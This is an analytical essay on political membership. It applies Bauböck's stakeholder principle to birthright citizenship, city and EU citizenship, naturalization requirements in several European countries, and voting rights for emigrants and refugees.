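In an executive order on 20 January 2025, President Trump tried to deny automatic citizenship to children born in the United States if neither parent was a citizen or permanent resident (Deccan Chronicle, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump’s Birthright Citizenship Order*, 2026). The administration argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which grants citizenship by birth, does not cover the children of people who have no permanent domicile in the country or owe it no allegiance.

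On 30 June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's birthright citizenship order by six votes to three. Five of the six justices held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, while Brett Kavanaugh relied on a federal statute (Samson, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship order*, 2026). The majority held that the Constitution gives citizenship to "every free-born person in this land" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court ends Trump’s birthright citizenship change*, 2026).

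The stakeholder principle does not support such a broad rule. Bauböck notes that criticism of the rule usually has an anti-immigration slant, but he could accept a law requiring a parent to have lived in the United States for a few years.

Trump's order tested the parents' immigration status and ignored how long they had lived in the country. It did not measure domicile, which may sound like a genuine link. A couple who entered illegally and have worked in Chicago for fifteen years live there in every practical sense, and their daughter will probably grow up there. An engineer on a temporary visa may stay for a decade. The order would have excluded their children along with the babies of tourists, and could have left some of them stateless. European states that count only legal residence make a milder version of the same mistake.

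It was also objectionable that Trump tried to narrow birthright citizenship by decree, because a main purpose of birthright citizenship is to stop rulers from choosing the future electorate. If Kavanaugh's reasoning had prevailed, Congress might have been able to narrow it by ordinary legislation. Because five justices relied on the Constitution, opponents now need an amendment or a Court willing to overrule the decision.

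The ruling also appears to prevent Congress from adopting the moderate residence condition that the stakeholder principle would allow. This is probably an acceptable drawback. The present rule gives American passports to some people who grew up elsewhere and hardly need them, but the order could have left children who grew up in the United States without citizenship there.

### Residence as the way into a city

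Florence provides services to the people who live there. It does not represent Florentines abroad. It also cannot choose its population, because international human rights law lets anyone lawfully in Italy live anywhere in the country. People also cross the borders of a small territory more often than those of a large one, so a birthright rule would exclude a large share of the city's residents. A native Florentine, a newcomer from Naples and Katharina all need buses and clean streets, and the city government has no reason to distinguish between them. Under Bauböck's rule, they become citizens of Florence when they move in and stop being citizens of Florence when they move out.

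Basing membership on residence suits Florence now because the city is part of Italy, which provides the more permanent kind of membership. Florence did not always have reason to use this rule. The free cities of medieval Italy had walls, controlled who settled there and usually passed citizenship down by birth, while the empires around them had subjects and shifting frontiers. Nation-states later took over citizenship and opened the borders between their towns.

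Katharina can already vote for the mayor, because EU law gives local voting rights to citizens of other member states. Her neighbour Amadou, who is Senegalese and has lived in the city for twenty years, cannot. When Bauböck wrote, twelve EU countries, Norway, Iceland and several Swiss cantons let foreign residents vote locally whatever their nationality, but Italy did not. Italy does let emigrants vote in local elections if they come back to cast their ballots, so a native Florentine who has spent thirty years in Berlin can help choose the mayor. The residence rule would give that vote to Amadou instead.

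Germany's Constitutional Court struck down local voting rights for foreigners in 1990, reasoning that the German people must be the electorate at every level of government. Austria's Constitutional Court ruled the same way in 2004. Bauböck replies that this reasoning treats cities as mere branches of the state, and that it cannot be right for EU members, which have to let each other's citizens vote locally. He also would not let cities decide whether foreigners can vote, because that rule determines who a city's voters are in the first place.

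Miller suspects that Bauböck has adopted the all-subjected principle for cities. Bauböck answers that foreign residents are outsiders only to the national polity and are full citizens of the city, where citizenship comes from residence. But in a city the all-subjected and stakeholder principles include nearly the same people, so it is hard to tell which one justifies the membership rule. Bauböck also admits that he once thought progressive local practice fit the all-subjected principle better, and that he restated his own principle to cover it. The revision is reasonable, but it means that the theory's fit with local practice is not independent evidence for it.

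Vienna is another difficult case because it is both a city and one of Austria's federal provinces, and its council is also the provincial parliament. An Italian who lives in Vienna therefore cannot vote for the city council, although Katharina can vote for the one in Florence. Bauböck treats such cities as parts of a federation, where membership follows national citizenship. Yet the Italian depends on Vienna's trams and housing as much as Katharina depends on Florence's, so the rule here reflects Austria's constitution more than how much residents depend on the city.

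Bauböck (2015), in *Morphing the Demos into the right shape*, describes birthright and residence as parts of one system in which each limits the other. People in a city of newcomers may plan only a few years ahead, but the surrounding state gives the city's institutions some stability. The state may exclude newcomers, but they can still vote in the city. This arrangement depends on most people staying in their own countries. In his later book, Bauböck concedes that birthright would lose its legitimacy if that stopped being true across the state system.

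### Membership through another polity

In federations and unions, people belong to one polity because they already belong to another. Federations and unions share sovereignty with their parts, which could often have been states themselves. Shared membership gives each citizen a stake in both levels of government.

In most federations, people are citizens of a member state because they are citizens of the federation. The Fourteenth Amendment makes American citizens also citizens of the state where they live. Bauböck imagines that it had instead made them citizens of the state where they were born. A woman born in New Jersey who moved to California would still vote in New Jersey and live under its laws, and the two states would resemble foreign countries with a treaty between them. A federation therefore needs to use residence to determine which member state a citizen belongs to at any given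 time.

In the European Union, people are Union citizens because they are citizens of a member state, as Katharina is of Austria. This arrangement lets member states remain independent while their citizens share a government. If Katharina had automatically become Italian when she moved to Florence, the Union would be turning into a federal state. Instead, the move let her use her rights as a Union citizen, such as voting in local elections, and left her Austrian citizenship unchanged. If she moved to Toronto, Austrian law would decide whether she could still vote for the European Parliament, which Bauböck finds somewhat incoherent.

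He thinks the Union needs citizens of its own because it makes binding decisions that affect them all. During the refugee crisis of 2015 and 2016, some national governments blocked a scheme to share out refugees, and a few countries had to take in most of them. In his view, the citizens of the states that refused had imposed this result on the citizens of the Union as a whole.

The drawback of deriving Union citizenship from state citizenship is that the Union does not set the rules for its own membership. Amadou has lived under EU law for twenty years without becoming a Union citizen, while people who bought Maltese citizenship became Union citizens with hardly any ties to Europe. The Union could admit people by residence instead. Bauböck objects that this would break the link between the Union and its states, leaving polities that people merely move in and out of, with no common citizenship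 to hold them together.

Brexit shows how the rules for cities and unions can give different results for the same person. An Englishwoman who had lived in Florence since 1995 lost her Union citizenship when the United Kingdom left at the end of January 2020, and with it her right under EU law to vote for the mayor. On Bauböck's theory, she had to lose her Union citizenship because her stake in the Union came through a state that had left it, but she should have kept her vote in Florence because she still lived there.

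## Long-term residents who are not citizens

Under Bauböck's residence rule, Amadou would automatically become a citizen of Florence. After twenty years in Italy, he should also have a right to Italian citizenship, but he would have to ask for it. Under present Italian law, he has been able to apply since his tenth year in the country, but he must prove a steady income, and officials have discretion to refuse him.

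Bauböck thinks long-term residents obviously have a stake in the state where they live, so they should be able to claim citizenship after a fixed period, and officials should have no discretion to refuse them. Because residence already shows this stake, he regards every further condition as suspect.

Bauböck compares income requirements for citizenship to the nineteenth-century laws that denied the vote to adults too poor to pay tax. When a country first admits a worker, it may reasonably want to know that she will not need welfare. But if she loses her job after fifteen years and claims benefits, she depends on the country's politics at least as much as before. Bauböck also asks why an offence too minor to justify deporting immigrants should bar them from citizenship, since they will go on living in the country either way. This argument doesn't cover immigrants who have committed grave crimes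 and whom the state cannot deport because they would face torture at home. But natives who commit grave crimes remain citizens, so the stakeholder principle gives no reason to exclude these immigrants for good.

Language tests are easier to defend, since someone who cannot follow a political debate will struggle to take part in it. Bauböck accepts tests that encourage people to learn. He objects when states use them to select who deserves membership, because those who fail usually stay in the country with a less secure status, which makes integrating harder. Naturalizations fell in Austria and the Netherlands after both countries tightened their rules in the 2000s.

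### Why an immigrant has to apply

Carens argued in 1989 that social membership gives people a moral claim to citizenship, and that they become members of a society by living there. Owen (2011), in *Transnational Citizenship and Rights of Political Participation*, identifies two reasons behind this view. The first is that newcomers form attachments over time, and their interests become bound up with those of their neighbours. The second is that they live under the state's authority, so on democratic grounds they should have full political rights. On this account, Amadou's twenty years of residence give him a full claim to citizenship whether or not he applies.

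In Bauböck's view, Amadou's years of residence give him a claim to citizenship, but he becomes a citizen only if he chooses to. A newcomer who applies declares that he wants to join a community that most members belong to from birth, and he publicly links his future to the country's. Bauböck thinks this commitment helps immigrants integrate.

An application is weak evidence of commitment, though. Nadia, the bus driver who wants a passport for travelling, would fill in the same form as someone who loves the country, and Bauböck does not want officials to judge her feelings. The application is easier to justify as a protection for the immigrant. Citizenship lasts for life and can bring duties such as military service, so an adult who already has one citizenship should be free to refuse another. Bauböck supports this freedom by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects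 the right to change one's nationality. This justification also explains why he might make an exception for stateless people, who have no other citizenship to rely on.

He has two objections to basing citizenship on social membership. People usually define a society by the borders of its state, so deriving political membership from membership in society seems circular. Social membership also does not easily explain why emigrants should stay citizens. If family ties across borders count, it is unclear why business ties should not.

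Owen, a British political theorist and one of the critics in *Democratic inclusion*, repairs the idea by counting only attachments that people value for their own sake and that come from living in a country or being raised by parents who lived there. This answers both objections, but it brings social membership so close to the stakeholder principle that the two will rarely differ on who has a claim. The main remaining difference is whether someone with a claim may turn citizenship down.

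### The case for compulsory citizenship

By 2005 Carens had come to think that long-term residents should not be allowed to decline citizenship. Ruth Rubio-Marín, a Spanish legal scholar, had argued the same in 2000. Both draw on the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote in 1983 that citizens who deny political rights to settled foreign residents rule over them as tyrants. If Walzer is right, a resident who declines citizenship is choosing political servitude, and a state that values autonomy should not offer her that choice.

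López-Guerra starts from the all-subjected principle, which he takes to mean that the demos should contain the people who live under a state's laws and nobody else, so he favours basing citizenship on residence. In 2015, Helder De Schutter and Lea Ypi argued that it is unfair for natives to carry the obligations of citizenship whether they want them or not while immigrants can live in the country for decades without taking them on. Honohan endorses their proposal.

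Bauböck replies that these arguments leave out the country of origin. Amadou is a foreign resident of Italy, but he is also a citizen of Senegal who lives abroad. A native Italian who has never moved has no tie to a second country, so it is not obviously unfair to give Amadou a choice that she never had. Compulsory citizenship would not make their obligations equal either, because if Amadou kept his Senegalese citizenship, he would still have rights and duties that she lacks. Honohan hopes that wider acceptance of dual citizenship will ease such conflicts. Bauböck doubts that countries of origin would let other states impose citizenship on their emigrants, or that dual citizenship settles questions such as where a person owes military service.

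The argument from obligations was stronger when citizenship carried more obligations. In 1889 France imposed citizenship at adulthood on foreigners born in its territory, largely so that they would serve in the army, but did not dare impose it on their immigrant parents. Bauböck also observes that natives who complain about immigrants free-riding generally want to make naturalization harder. He admits that this does not settle what would be just.

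His reply is less effective against Walzer, because Amadou's vote in Senegal gives him no influence over the Italian parliament, which sets his taxes and can change the terms of his residence permit.

### Owen's antinomy of incorporation

Owen finds both sides' arguments compelling and calls the conflict between them the antinomy of incorporation. He agrees with Carens and Rubio-Marín that the state should not leave settled residents without political rights, even if those residents would accept this, and with Bauböck that national citizenship should be voluntary. These conclusions conflict only if political rights have to come with national citizenship, and Owen sees no reason why they must.

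Under his proposal, foreign residents would automatically receive full political rights after a qualifying period and would be entitled to citizenship if they asked for it. Citizenship would add diplomatic protection, an unconditional right to return from abroad and the ability to pass citizenship on to children born elsewhere. Because these additions tie a person's future to the country beyond her present residence, it makes sense to require her to choose them.

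In the same paper, Owen answers two objections from Bauböck. Bauböck argued that a resident who can naturalize already has a way to get the vote. If she does not use it, she resembles a citizen who stays at home on election day, and an argument for forcing her to naturalize would have to overcome the usual objections to compulsory voting. Owen answers that a citizen who abstains is exercising her political freedom, whereas a resident without political rights lacks that freedom. He concedes that foreign residents have some political freedom, through local votes and the protection of their country of origin, but he thinks the proper standard is equality with others who live under the same laws.

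Bauböck's comparison works where naturalization requires a few years' residence and little more than a form. A citizen who skips one election can vote in the next, but where naturalization is harder, a foreigner who changes her mind about it may have to pay a fee, pass a test, wait for years and perhaps give up her old nationality. Each extra requirement strengthens the case for giving residents the vote without citizenship.

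The other objection is that Owen's scheme would give people odd reasons to naturalize. If residents already had the vote, the main advantages of citizenship would be rights usable abroad, and wanting those hardly expresses commitment to the country. Owen replies that he is not trying to create incentives. He wants a suitable status both for residents who value the state only because it protects them and for those who also value belonging to it. But Nadia would still apply because she wants to travel, and a devoted resident might never apply. The scheme's real merit is that both could vote without first becoming citizens.

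### Voting without citizenship

New Zealand comes close to what Owen proposes. Foreigners who may stay indefinitely can vote for its parliament after a year's residence, though only citizens can stand for election. In 2008 Bauböck counted three other countries (Chile, Malawi and Uruguay) that gave long-term residents a national vote, all with restrictions. Ecuador gave them one in its constitution the same year. Voting rights in local elections are much more common, but governments can withdraw them. In 2025 Estonia amended its constitution for security reasons to take the local vote away from Russian and Belarusian citizens living there. These residents still depended on their towns as much as before.

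Bauböck does not think that justice requires letting foreigners vote in national elections if they are free to naturalize. He also thinks that voters should be citizens, because they act on behalf of the whole citizenry, including children and others who cannot vote. If many voters were foreigners, he argues, the electorate could no longer represent the citizenry properly. This is not very convincing, because a Tongan mother with permanent residence in Auckland may have children who are New Zealand citizens, and she has as much reason to consider their future as any citizen does.

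Foreign residents would lack some of the security of citizenship even if they could vote in every election, because their rights depend on living in the country. If Amadou spent several years in Dakar caring for his parents, he could lose his right to return to Florence. He also could not pass his resident status on to a child born in Dakar. Bauböck therefore treats resident status as a supplement to citizenship, not a full replacement.

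### Temporary and irregular migrants

Neither a student on a one-year exchange nor a fruit picker who comes for a single season has a claim to citizenship, but the state must still protect their rights and let them challenge its decisions. Bauböck worries that theories centred on long-term residents overlook such people, who are exposed to domination partly because nobody expects them to become members.

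Governments can also keep classifying people as temporary, however many years they spend in the country. Suppose a fruit picker returns on a new nine-month visa every year for twelve years. By now, much of her life depends on the country where she works. A rule based on people's stakes would count the time she has spent there, whatever her permit is called.

The same reasoning applies to irregular migrants, who live in a country without permission. Bauböck agrees with Carens that those who have stayed a long time have a claim to legal status and the equal rights that come with it. It seems to follow that their years without legal status should count towards citizenship too. A cook who has worked in Milan without papers for ten years depends on Italy as much as a colleague who has them. A government that worries about rewarding people for breaking immigration law could fine the cook and still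 count those ten years.

### Recent changes in four countries

Sweden used to come closer to the stakeholder principle than most European states. On 6 June 2026 it raised its residence requirement for citizenship from five years to eight. According to the Swedish Migration Agency's *New rules for Swedish citizenship from 6 June 2026* (2026), refugees must now wait seven years instead of four, and spouses and partners of Swedes must wait seven instead of three. Applicants must also earn about 20,000 kronor a month before tax and show that they know the Swedish language and Swedish society.

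The differences between groups are harder to defend than the general increase. A Norwegian can apply after two years, though she depends on Sweden no more than a Syrian refugee who has lived there for six. The refugee probably depends on it more, because he has no other state to protect him. The income rule also excludes people with an obvious stake. A woman who has spent twenty years in Malmö raising three children on her husband's salary would normally fail it, because the agency does not count a partner's income or the applicant's savings.

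Sweden has also tightened the rules for children. Bauböck had praised it for letting parents obtain a child's citizenship by declaration, but most children must now make a full application. Those under fifteen still need only three years' residence. Older children need five, and from sixteen they must also show knowledge of Swedish and of Swedish society. A girl who arrives at fourteen will turn eighteen before she has the five years, so she will fall under the adult rules and have to wait until she is at least twenty-one, even though she finished school in Sweden.

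Sweden also introduced the rules in an objectionable way. *Sweden's first-ever citizenship test* (Carlsson, 2026) reports that almost 900 people sat the first test of social knowledge that August before the pass mark was set. The new requirements also apply to people who applied under the old ones and were still awaiting a decision. *Nya regler om medborgarskap kan tillämpas på äldre ansökningar* (Eriksson, 2026) reports that a court in Malmö accepted this in September. Applicants therefore lost much of the certainty that general rules are supposed to give them.

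On the day the law took effect, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson described the passport as a receipt for loyalty to the new country (Palmgren, 2026, *Kristersson om nya medborgarskapslagen*). The stakeholder principle does not require people to prove their loyalty to have a claim to citizenship. The longer wait matters more because Sweden has made residence less secure. According to The Local's *The new migration rules that have changed life in Sweden for foreigners* (2026), refugees can no longer get permanent Swedish residence permits, though they can get long-term status under EU law after five years. Since July the authorities have also been able to withdraw permits for "poor conduct", which the law does not define.

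Portugal went further and doubled its requirement from five years to ten in May 2026, according to *How Portugal Stacks Up Against the Rest of Europe* (The Portugal News, 2026). More than 1,200 foreign residents complained that the new law upset their expectations (The Portugal News, 2026, *More than 1,200 foreign residents file complaint over Portugal Nationality Law changes*). Many of them hold golden visas, residence permits that require investors to spend only about a week a year in the country. They may be right to complain that the government changed its terms, but most of them can have little stake in Portugal. A Nepalese farm worker who has lived there all year round for six years has a much larger stake, yet the law makes him wait just as long. Portugal could have counted days spent in the country instead, which would have excluded the absent investors without delaying him.

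Germany cut its residence requirement for citizenship from eight years to five in 2024 and let especially well-integrated immigrants apply after three. In October 2025 the Bundestag abolished the three-year route and kept the five-year rule. The stakeholder principle gives little reason to regret this. The fast route rewarded excellent German and achievements such as success at work or volunteering, but learning German quickly does not give someone a stake in the country sooner.

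Italy still requires most non-EU immigrants to live there for ten years before they can apply for citizenship. A referendum in June 2025 proposed halving this period. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted agreed, but turnout was only about 30 per cent, short of the majority needed for the result to be valid. Italians living abroad could vote in the referendum, but the foreign residents who stood to gain from it could not.

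Bauböck's discussion of Switzerland suggests that the foreigners need not have had a vote on their own inclusion. In 1971 Swiss men voted to give women the vote. He argues that this result was legitimate even though only men took part, and that a refusal would have been unjust even if women had taken part. If justice requires a group's inclusion, changing who votes on it does not remove that requirement. This supports the immigrants' case in Italy only if justice requires a wait shorter than ten years.

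### How many years make a stake?

The stakeholder principle doesn't specify how long immigrants should wait for citizenship, but it does give the wait a purpose, which is to distinguish people who have settled in a country from people who are passing through. One year would be too short, because many students and posted workers stay that long and then leave. Five years is easier to defend. Most legal immigrants can already gain long-term resident status under EU law by then, so a government that requires a longer stay for citizenship should explain what it learns from the extra years.

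A democracy deciding how long immigrants must wait for citizenship could check its records of who leaves. If many immigrants who have stayed for five years leave before their tenth, a longer wait may help to identify those with a lasting stake. If nearly all of them stay, a longer wait only delays citizenship for people who already have that stake. The delay harms them because they live under governments they had no part in choosing. Sweden elects its parliament every four years, so an immigrant who waits eight years for citizenship misses two general elections.

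This reasoning gives no basis for choosing between four years and six, but a legislature has to choose a number. It does require countries that ask for ten years to justify it, and wanting more loyal or richer citizens is not enough. The number of years is only part of the problem. Amadou met Italy's requirement a decade ago, and a shorter one would not help him if he failed the income test or an official used discretion to refuse him.

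## Citizens who live abroad and their descendants

Katharina left Graz nine years ago but can still vote in Austria's national elections, because Austria lets all its citizens vote from the age of sixteen, wherever they live. Her daughter Lena will also be able to vote at sixteen, even if she never spends a year in Austria. If Lena has a daughter, Nina, in Florence, Nina can inherit Austrian citizenship and eventually vote in Austrian parliamentary elections too.

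Bauböck would have Katharina keep her citizenship for life and leave Austria to decide whether she can vote. He would make Lena Austrian from birth but not let her vote until she had lived in Austria for some time. He would not make Nina Austrian automatically. If Lena had lived in Vienna before Nina was born, however, Lena would count as an emigrant herself, and by the same reasoning Nina would have the status Lena has now.

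Lena can have citizenship without a vote because the two serve different interests. Citizenship gives her the help of Austrian consulates and a right to move to Austria. She may not need either for decades, but she must already have them when she does, for instance if she wants to move to Graz at forty to care for her grandmother. In the meantime, nobody in Austria loses influence over the government. A vote immediately affects other people's schools and taxes, so Bauböck thinks it requires a stake that is already active.

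Bauböck draws the line between mother and daughter partly because migrants' political ties across borders rarely outlast the generation that left. This is true only on average. Rubio-Marín (2006) points out in *Transnational Politics and the Democratic Nation-State* that the children of immigrants may stay attached to their parents' country if the country where they grow up excludes them because of their race or origin. The rule will also give the wrong result for some individuals. Lena may spend every August in Graz and follow Austrian politics closely, while a colleague of Katharina's who left Vienna thirty years ago no longer knows who the chancellor is. Under Bauböck's scheme, Austria could give the colleague a vote but not Lena.

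Bauböck once suggested that hurdles to voting from abroad, such as having to travel to an embassy, would select the citizens with a real stake. He now thinks they would mainly select the rich, the educated and the partisan, and would not stop people who vote for extreme nationalists from a safe distance. A period of residence is a fairer test for Lena, because she has a right to move to Austria and can easily prove that she has lived there.

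Austria should make an exception to the limit for grandchildren who would otherwise be stateless, even though the country where they are growing up has the greater duty to admit them.

### Is an emigrant owed a vote?

By 2020, 141 countries, about three-quarters of the total, had given citizens abroad a legal right to vote (Burton 2026, *Are We the People?*). More than 100 of them had introduced this right only since 1990. In 1970 only nine countries let emigrants in general vote, though others made exceptions for groups such as soldiers and diplomats. About 200 million people living abroad now have the legal right to vote, but many countries have never set up a way for them to use it, and turnout is usually low.

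In Bauböck's view, states may give permanent emigrants a vote but do not have to. Katharina has a stake in Austria because she grew up there, her parents live there and she may return. But she does not live under most of its laws, and the claims of people who do can outweigh hers. He would therefore let a legislature set conditions, such as a minimum period of earlier residence, a maximum number of years abroad or a declared intention to return. But he thinks the legislature should not normally take the vote away from emigrants who have long had it.

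Citizens who are abroad temporarily or on state service also have a right to vote from there. An Austrian student who spends a year in Lisbon will come home to live under the parliament elected in her absence. Soldiers and diplomats are abroad because the state sent them, and politics at home determines what they do there. Some states have neglected people with these stronger claims. When Bauböck wrote in 2007, Italy let permanent emigrants vote from abroad, but not people who were away temporarily. Malta allowed citizens to register only if they had spent six of the previous eighteen months in the country. Some Maltese parties tried to remove a leading Green politician from the roll because his job with the European Green Party kept him in Brussels too much.

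Once a state has paid for polling stations or postal ballots for these groups, it can include permanent emigrants at little extra cost. Bauböck sees this as a reason to let them vote, but not as proof that the state must.

López-Guerra accepts that people who are away temporarily may vote, but argued in 2005 that a democracy must exclude permanent expatriates because voters choose a government for those who live under it. If Katharina votes, she may help impose a government on people in Graz that they would not have chosen, while she escapes most of its decisions. Burton recounts that López-Guerra considers an emigrant's property, relatives and love of her country irrelevant, because none of them shows that she is governed from there. Some states tax or conscript citizens abroad, but López-Guerra replies that these duties are a small part of a legal system and that a state can rarely enforce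 its laws outside its territory.

Owen answers that a state's decisions bind its absent citizens too. In 2011 the British government proposed a flat-rate pension that it would pay only to citizens living in the United Kingdom. A Briton in Spain was subject to that decision just as much as one in Leeds, since it determined what each could claim. But Owen concedes that the Briton in Spain was subject to it only because he was still a citizen. If a state cancelled people's citizenship when they settled abroad, its decisions would no longer bind them in this way, so his argument cannot show that emigrants should be members in the first place.

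Bauböck goes further in his reply, arguing that if only residents belong to a democratic people, emigrants should lose their citizenship when they settle abroad. López-Guerra is ready to accept this, but emigrants would then lose their citizenship just when they may need its protection. Even so, Austria could consistently let Katharina remain a citizen and still refuse her the vote.

Rubio-Marín comes close to this position. She argues that emigrants have a right to keep their original nationality, even after they naturalize elsewhere, because it preserves their sense of identity, their ties and their option to return. She does not think they also have a right to vote, because public authority mostly affects those who live under it. Austrian laws on nationality or military service may affect Katharina, but she is not "directly and comprehensively affected" by Austrian policy as a whole. States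 may still give emigrants the vote, and Rubio-Marín thinks the case for this is stronger where many of them eventually return.

She also rejects the argument that Katharina needs an Austrian vote because she cannot vote in Italian national elections. Katharina lives in Italy, so Italy has the main responsibility for including her. Bauböck agrees. Otherwise Italy could refuse to offer Amadou citizenship on the grounds that he can already vote in Senegal.

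The American legal scholar Spiro makes a stronger case for letting emigrants vote in *Perfecting Political Diaspora*. He argues that many keep important interests in their home countries and can follow events there as easily as residents do. Rubio-Marín, who draws partly on his work, mentions emigrants who own houses, support relatives, invest their savings or plan to go back. Spiro concludes that fears of ignorant or irresponsible voters are exaggerated, and that in some circumstances emigrants have an individual right to vote, much as residents do.

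This is a good answer to people who doubt that emigrants know or care enough to vote. It is a weaker answer to López-Guerra, who could accept that Katharina reads an Austrian newspaper every morning and still object that she lives in Florence. On balance, Bauböck's position seems right. López-Guerra shows why residents have the stronger claim, but emigrants' continuing ties are a good enough reason for a state to include them if it chooses.

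The political theorist Chaim Gans proposed a compromise in which members of a national diaspora would vote only on matters such as the nation's identity and membership. Parliament could hold special referendums on these matters or let the diaspora elect delegates who vote on nothing else. Bauböck doubts that anyone could separate these matters from ordinary politics, and he fears that emigrants' votes could do the most harm here. Some emigrants still picture the country as it was when they left and oppose any accommodation with its minorities, whom they no longer live alongside. He acknowledges that other expatriate communities have supported democracy and peace settlements.

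### When votes from abroad change the result

Suppose that 4 million residents and 600,000 expatriates vote in a presidential election. Residents prefer Candidate A by 52 per cent to 48, and expatriates prefer Candidate B by 65 per cent to 35.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Residents | 2,080,000 | 1,920,000 |
| Expatriates | 210,000 | 390,000 |
| Total | 2,290,000 | 2,310,000 |

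Candidate A leads by 160,000 votes among residents, but Candidate B wins the election by 20,000. Only 13 per cent of the votes come from abroad.

Voters abroad also decided Cape Verde's presidential election in 2006, although they cast only 6.5 per cent of all votes. President Pedro Pires finished 24 votes behind his challenger, Carlos Veiga, among voters at home, but won because about 65 per cent of those abroad supported him.

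Bauböck does not think such cases count against external voting. If Candidate B also won among women or people under thirty, either group could just as well have tipped the result, and nobody would say that group should not have voted. The comparison holds if expatriates belong in the electorate. But López-Guerra would say that women and young people have to live under Candidate B, while most of the 390,000 expatriates do not. The comparison therefore cannot persuade someone who doubts that expatriates should vote at all. A close result also makes the disadvantage to residents obvious, since they get a president most of them voted against.

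However, Bauböck would let a country exclude permanent emigrants and enfranchise only people who are away temporarily if expatriates could outnumber residents or otherwise dominate the election. This could happen in small countries with high emigration, including some Pacific island states. In 2000 a commission in Belize advised against external voting because a single vote sometimes decided elections there. Men once cited a similar fear of being outvoted to oppose women's suffrage, but democracies had to include women whatever the effect on elections, because women lived under the same laws as men.

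A parliament can also limit the effect of votes from abroad by reserving seats for expatriates. Suppose that the country in the table elects a parliament of 100 members by proportional representation, with the same division of votes between Party A and Party B. Residents fill 94 of the seats, 49 for Party A and 45 for Party B. Expatriates, who cast 13 per cent of the votes, fill only the other six, two for Party A and four for Party B. Party A wins by 51 seats to 49, so the residents' choice stands.

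Reserved seats can also give expatriates too much weight. If a parliament allots seats by the number of people entitled to vote, and a quarter of expatriates but three-quarters of residents vote, each vote cast abroad counts three times as much as one cast at home. Critics accused Franjo Tudjman's government in Croatia of giving too many seats to Croats abroad. A reform in 1999 tied the number of these seats to turnout among Croats abroad.

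Italy has kept the share of reserved seats low. Its citizens abroad made up roughly a tenth of the electorate in 2022 but elected only 12 of the 600 members of parliament. Even so, a few reserved seats can decide who governs, as they did in the Italian Senate after the 2006 election. In the example above, Party B would have won by 51 seats to 49 if it had taken all six reserved seats.

Spiro thinks separate representation makes sense where expatriates have distinct interests. He would accept giving their votes less weight where they are numerous and the state grants citizenship abroad very easily. Bauböck would normally count their votes with everyone else's. In his view, the only reason to let expatriates vote is that they belong to the same political community as residents. He also argues that separate representatives for expatriates would spend most of their time on laws that hardly affect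 people abroad. An advisory council could represent expatriates on matters such as consular services. He accepts reserved seats only where expatriates' votes might otherwise overwhelm those of residents.

Reserved seats would not have changed the presidential election in the table, because a country can have only one president. If the country had counted each expatriate's vote as half, Candidate A would have won by 70,000, but this would have openly treated voters as unequal. Limiting the vote to recent emigrants would be better, since everyone who qualified would have an equal vote.

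### Who decides whether emigrants may vote?

Suppose the same country holds a referendum on letting emigrants vote in future. Residents oppose the idea by 55 per cent to 45, while 90 per cent of emigrants support it. The proposal fails by 400,000 votes if only the 4 million residents vote, but passes by 80,000 if the 600,000 emigrants vote too.

Owen objects that Bauböck leaves the choice of whether emigrants can vote to whoever already has the vote, without explaining why they should make it. Emigrants will be consulted only if their country has already enfranchised them, so the electorate is arbitrary either way. This is the democratic boundary problem again, and it is awkward for Bauböck because he thinks either outcome would be legitimate. In the Swiss case, he could say that justice required votes for women regardless of who took part in the referendum. He cannot say this about emigrants,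 so it matters more who decides.

Owen argues that all citizens, wherever they live, should take part in deciding who may vote. A law on that question changes what it means to be a citizen, so it binds Katharina as much as her parents. Making it without her would treat her as a subject rather than an equal. A state could still require emigrants to come home to vote if voting abroad cost too much.

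He is also suspicious of rules that let only some emigrants vote. A country may have to spell out what counts as a stake in its own circumstances. But if it accepts that two emigrants both have a stake, it needs a good reason to give the vote only to the one who left more recently.

Owen's rule relies on a list of citizens that an earlier electorate drew up. If the country passes citizenship down without limit, emigrants' great-grandchildren who have never been there could help vote themselves into the electorate. The rule works much better if citizenship by descent stops with the emigrants' children.

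Bauböck prefers residents because they are fully subject to the government they elect. But Amadou is also fully subject to the Italian government, and he cannot vote in Italian referendums. Bauböck's reason therefore supports letting everyone who lives in the country decide, and most states have a different electorate. Owen is right that existing voters have no special authority here, but in practice they will have to decide because no other body can change the law. Bauböck sensibly adds that emigrants who already have the vote must be represented in any decision to abolish it.

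### People driven out or cut off by a border

Bosnia's first postwar elections took place in 1996, while several hundred thousand refugees were still abroad. Militias had driven many of them out to change the ethnic make-up of their towns. If only the remaining residents had voted, the elections would have ratified the expulsions. The Dayton peace agreement therefore generally let refugees vote in the municipality where they had been registered in the 1991 census.

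Bauböck thinks that people driven out by violence have a right to vote in the first elections after a conflict, if this is practicable. They would still have been voters at home if the state had protected them, so letting them vote repairs part of the wrong and restores the electorate that existed before the expulsions. López-Guerra rejects this claim because the reason someone left does not change who lives under the government now. Probably the strongest objection to his rule, which bases the vote on residence alone, is that a regime could expel its opponents and then win a democratic election without them.

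The claim weakens as refugees settle elsewhere for good. After twenty years in Vienna, a Bosnian may have no more connection to her home town than a voluntary emigrant has. Others keep hoping for decades to return, and the number of years abroad does not show which refugees still do. Bauböck therefore recommends that countries recovering from war or dictatorship include emigrants generously, though he does not think justice always requires it. Ashwini Vasanthakumar, a political theorist writing in Bowman's volume, also bases exiles' claims on their stake in how their country fares, and concludes that they can legitimately have some influence there.

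Votes from abroad can serve people who stayed behind, as they did in Bulgaria. In 1989 nearly 370,000 ethnic Turks left for Turkey to escape a campaign of forced assimilation. Bulgaria later allowed dual citizenship and external voting, expecting to attract ethnic Bulgarians abroad. In the 2001 election, about 50,000 external votes came from Turkey and only 4,000 from everywhere else. Three-quarters of the votes from Turkey went to the party that mainly represented Bulgaria's Turkish minority.

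Other people lost their citizenship without moving, because a border changed. After the First World War, Hungary's new borders left millions of Hungarian speakers in neighbouring states. Since 2011 Hungary has let their descendants become citizens without living in the country. In 2014 about 128,000 citizens without a Hungarian address voted, overwhelmingly for the governing party. Most of them had never lived under Hungarian law, yet they could vote by post, while emigrants who still had a Hungarian address had to go to an embassy or consulate.

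Bauböck thinks such minorities usually need language rights or self-government where they live more than a vote in another state. A minority that already governs itself within its own country cannot normally claim the external vote as well. If the kin state intervenes, the minority's grievances can easily become a conflict between two governments. He accepts that the kin state may protect the minority temporarily, under an agreement between both states.

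### Time limits in court

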